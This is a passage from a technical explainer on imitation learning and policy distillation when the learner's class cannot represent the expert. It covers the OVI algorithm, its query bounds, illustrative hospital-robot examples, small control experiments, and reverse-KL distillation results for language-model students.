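The expert's states may still be poor starting points for practice. A humanoid might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point even if it can never reach that point itself. Ideally, the learner would start from states that the best policy in its own class visits, but it has not yet found that policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add states from other recordings, such as suboptimal demonstrations by robots. For the wide robot, trips by an older robot that took the long way round would help. They prove that the benefit depends on how well the combined states cover those of the best policy the learner can carry out. In their experiments on continuous control and walking tasks,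 with several causes of misspecification, recordings with better coverage led to better performance.

### Learning the expert's values

OVI, an algorithm by Viano and colleagues, queries the expert for actions. It needs a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the expert's Q, but it doesn't need a policy class that contains the expert's policy.

By the performance difference lemma, the performance gap is the sum over all steps of the difference in Q between the expert's action and the learner's, in the states the learner reaches. The learner doesn't know Q, but if Q is in 𝒬, the gap can't exceed the sum of the largest differences that any candidates give. OVI therefore looks for a policy for which even the least favorable candidate shows little difference. It learns one step of the task at a time. For step h, it works as follows:

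1. Follow the policies already learned for steps 1 to h − 1. Record the state reached and ask the expert for an action there. Repeat this in n episodes.
2. Begin with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.
3. Find the candidate in 𝒬 that most favors the expert's recorded actions over the current policy's.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(η × its value under that candidate), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescale.
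5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for K rounds on the same data. The final policy for step h is the average of the K policies.

OVI learns one step at a time, so the earlier policies, which determine the states at step h, are already fixed when it learns that step. If it updated all the steps together, each update would also change the states where it measures the difference.

The number of queries follows from two requirements. For the averaged policy to come within ε of the expert, K must be of order H²R² log(A)/ε². The estimates must also be accurate for every policy that step 4 could produce. Since each one combines up to K candidates, there are roughly |𝒬|^K of them, and the logarithm of that number is K log |𝒬|. This makes n of order (H²R²/ε²) · K log |𝒬|. Over H steps, the total number of queries is of order

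H⁵R⁴ log(A) log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. With 20 steps, three actions, a million candidates, R = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 9.5 trillion. A variant that reuses the expert's answers needs about 54 million queries, though still trillions of practice episodes. If 𝒬 is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, the original algorithm also needs only on the order of H³R² log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε² queries, because an average of many candidates is then just another candidate.

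These guarantees bound the amount of data needed, but not the size of the learner. With the constants in the proof, K is about 6.3 million in this example, and OVI has to store that many value functions for each step. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small student can represent the resulting policy, which experiments would have to test.

### Simple values and complicated policies

One of Viano and colleagues' examples shows how much simpler the values can be than the expert's policy. In hospital terms, the robot sees a picture of n black or white pixels and chooses one of three doors. Two are equally good, and the third leads to a dead end. The porter uses a complicated rule based on the picture to choose between the good doors. At the second step, he takes an action that earns half a point, although another would earn a full point.

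A policy class that works for any such porter must contain every possible rule. With 20 pixels, log |Π| is then at least 727,000. For u = δ = 0.05, the earlier elimination formula for cloning gives 14.5 million demonstrations, and this number doubles with each additional pixel. But each good door is worth half a point whatever the picture shows, and the third door is worth nothing, so one value function describes every porter. For Viano and colleagues' class with two adjustable numbers, OVI's bound is about 100,000 queries for any number of pixels, ignoring constants.

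The example compares guarantees, not the difficulty of the task. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that a single simple policy is optimal for every version of the task. A cloned policy that picked a different good door from the expert's would also lose nothing.

If the expert is optimal, a value class never has to be larger than a policy class. The learner can turn each candidate policy into a value function that gives the maximum reward R to every action the policy might take and 0 to the rest. OVI works with these values even though they are not the expert's true values. This construction fails for experts that sometimes choose badly. If the porter takes the right corridor 90 percent of the time and a worthless one otherwise, both corridors get the value R. A learner that relies on these values chooses evenly between them and earns 0.4 points per step less than the porter.

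### Why demonstrations are not enough

OVI has to query states that the expert wouldn't visit. Suppose the lobby has two doors. The porter always takes the left door, which leads to the ward, and delivers the parcel. The right door leads to a fork, where one branch goes to the ward and the other to a locked dock. The porter knows which branch leads to the ward, so both lobby doors are worth 1 to him. The learner has two candidate value functions, which differ only in which branch they favor at the fork.

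No demonstration shows the fork, so the candidates can't be distinguished even with unlimited data. Asking the expert once at the fork would be enough to distinguish them. A learner that chooses actions by their value rates both lobby doors equally, so it goes right half the time. At the fork it has to guess, so in at least one version of the hospital it loses at least a quarter of a delivery on average.

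Behavior cloning solves this case by copying the left turn. A larger version prevents this by adding many starting states, where the expert's choice in one doesn't reveal the choice in another. Viano and colleagues prove that with X states, two decisions and two candidate value functions, any method that uses only demonstrations can need on the order of X/ε demonstrations. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.05, that is about 20,000. The bound doesn't apply if the expert's trips cover the states well enough, but Viano and colleagues don't consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice.

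### Experiments with shrinking networks

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four small control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up two kinds of pendulum, and landing a simulated spacecraft. The experts were networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 neurons each. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories. For interactive methods, the expert labeled one of the learner's trajectories in each of 10 rounds. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

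With 64 neurons per layer, behavior cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI did well even with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL, which was also tested, learns values from demonstrations alone and needs a class that also contains the value functions of the learner's own policies. On pole balancing and one of the pendulum tasks, the value-based methods, OVI and SPOIL, clearly beat cloning and DAgger. On the other two tasks, the interactive methods, OVI and DAgger, did best. Learning values and querying the expert are therefore separate advantages, and how much each matters depends on the task.

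Unlike the version of OVI in the theorem, the one in these experiments trains one policy for all steps and mixes expert trajectories with the learner's. It also trains a value network alongside the policy network, so it has more parameters during training than cloning or DAgger at the same width.

In another test on an artificial task, OVI reached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger, but its trajectories never became more similar to the expert's. DAgger's trajectories did, because DAgger used its queries to learn which of many equally good actions the expert preferred.

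### What the teacher reveals

The reverse KL divergence, the usual training loss in on-policy distillation, suits small students. If a teacher writes half its solutions in algebra and half in prose, a student that learns to reproduce only the algebraic solutions has a reverse divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its forward divergence is infinite because that measure requires the student to cover everything the teacher might write.

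Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, ask how much data this takes when the class may not contain the teacher. After T episodes, their bounds on the learner's divergence have the form

C_app · (smallest divergence in the class) + C_est · log(|Π|/δ)/T.

The analysis covers text generated by the student and text generated by the teacher. In both cases, the teacher provides either its probabilities for all A possible tokens at each point or only its probability for the token in the text.

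| Who writes the text | What the teacher reveals | Order of C_est |
|---|---|---|
| Student | All probabilities | B |
| Teacher | All probabilities | B |
| Teacher | Probability of the written token | B∞ |
| Student | Probability of the written token | At least B∞ · m/log(em) |

B limits how much of a student's average divergence can come from rare, very bad texts. The stronger limit B∞ requires that no text be more than e^(B∞) times as likely under a student as under the teacher. Both can grow with H. The number m is the smallest of A, |Π| and e^(B∞).

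With 1,000 tokens, a million students and B∞ = 10, m is 1,000, and the last row is about 126 times as large as the one above it, ignoring constants. If the student writes "cat" and learns that the teacher gives it a probability of 0.0001, it still doesn't know which of the other 999 tokens the teacher prefers. A token the teacher wrote reveals something about its preferences, and the full list of probabilities reveals them completely. Observing only one action at a time makes learning harder here, as it does in reward-based learning, even though an expert is available.

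Liu and colleagues also show that common training objectives can fail even when the learner sees all of the expert's action probabilities. In the courier example, suppose one policy usually goes to the basement, and a second would act terribly there but almost never goes. If training starts with the first policy, most of the data come from the basement, where the second looks worse. Each update therefore keeps the first policy, although the second is nearly perfect on its own trips. DAgger's guarantee does not rule out this failure, because it compares the learner with the best policy on the states collected during training.

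The remedy is to give less weight to states that a candidate would rarely reach. Each loss gets the weight

min{1, probability that the candidate gets there / probability that the current student gets there}.

If the candidate enters the basement on 1 percent of trips and the current student on 90 percent, losses there get a weight of about 0.011, the ratio of the two. The learner can compute this ratio because the transition probabilities cancel, as they do in log loss. Capping the weight at 1 prevents a few rare texts from dominating the estimate. Liu and colleagues also cap the total loss of each text, and their algorithm achieves the optimal rate in the first row of the table.

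### When interaction helps

Interaction improves the dependence on the horizon when the learner can't avoid some mistakes but can recover from them, as in the basement example. For text, Rohatgi and colleagues' barrier also applies to interactive methods that learn step by step. They leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid it.

With OVI, interaction instead reduces what the learner has to represent. However, its bound grows as H⁵, whereas the bound for log-loss cloning of a deterministic expert in a fixed class has no explicit dependence on H. Viano and colleagues don't know whether this stronger dependence is necessary. If the class already contains the policy of a deterministic, noise-free expert, interaction neither reduces what the learner has to represent nor improves the dependence on H in the worst case.

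Liu and colleagues found that text from the teacher can be as useful as text from the student. This is consistent with the lower bound for learning values from demonstrations because they assume that the teacher has some chance of writing anything a student writes, so the teacher's text eventually covers the student's. The porter who always goes left violates this assumption because he never reaches the fork. A teacher that samples from its probabilities may satisfy it, but B∞ can be large.

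For language models, Viano and colleagues report a related theorem from Zhang, Gai and colleagues' 2026 study of post-training. If the student can't represent the teacher, the amount of data needed for offline imitation must depend on how well the teacher's text covers what the student needs. On-policy distillation can avoid this dependence if the teacher's preferences among tokens agree with the reward. Zhang, Gai and colleagues also found that some students matched their teacher's accuracy while choosing tokens with very different probabilities, much as OVI matched the expert's reward without copying its trajectories. Viano and colleagues have not yet tested OVI on language models.
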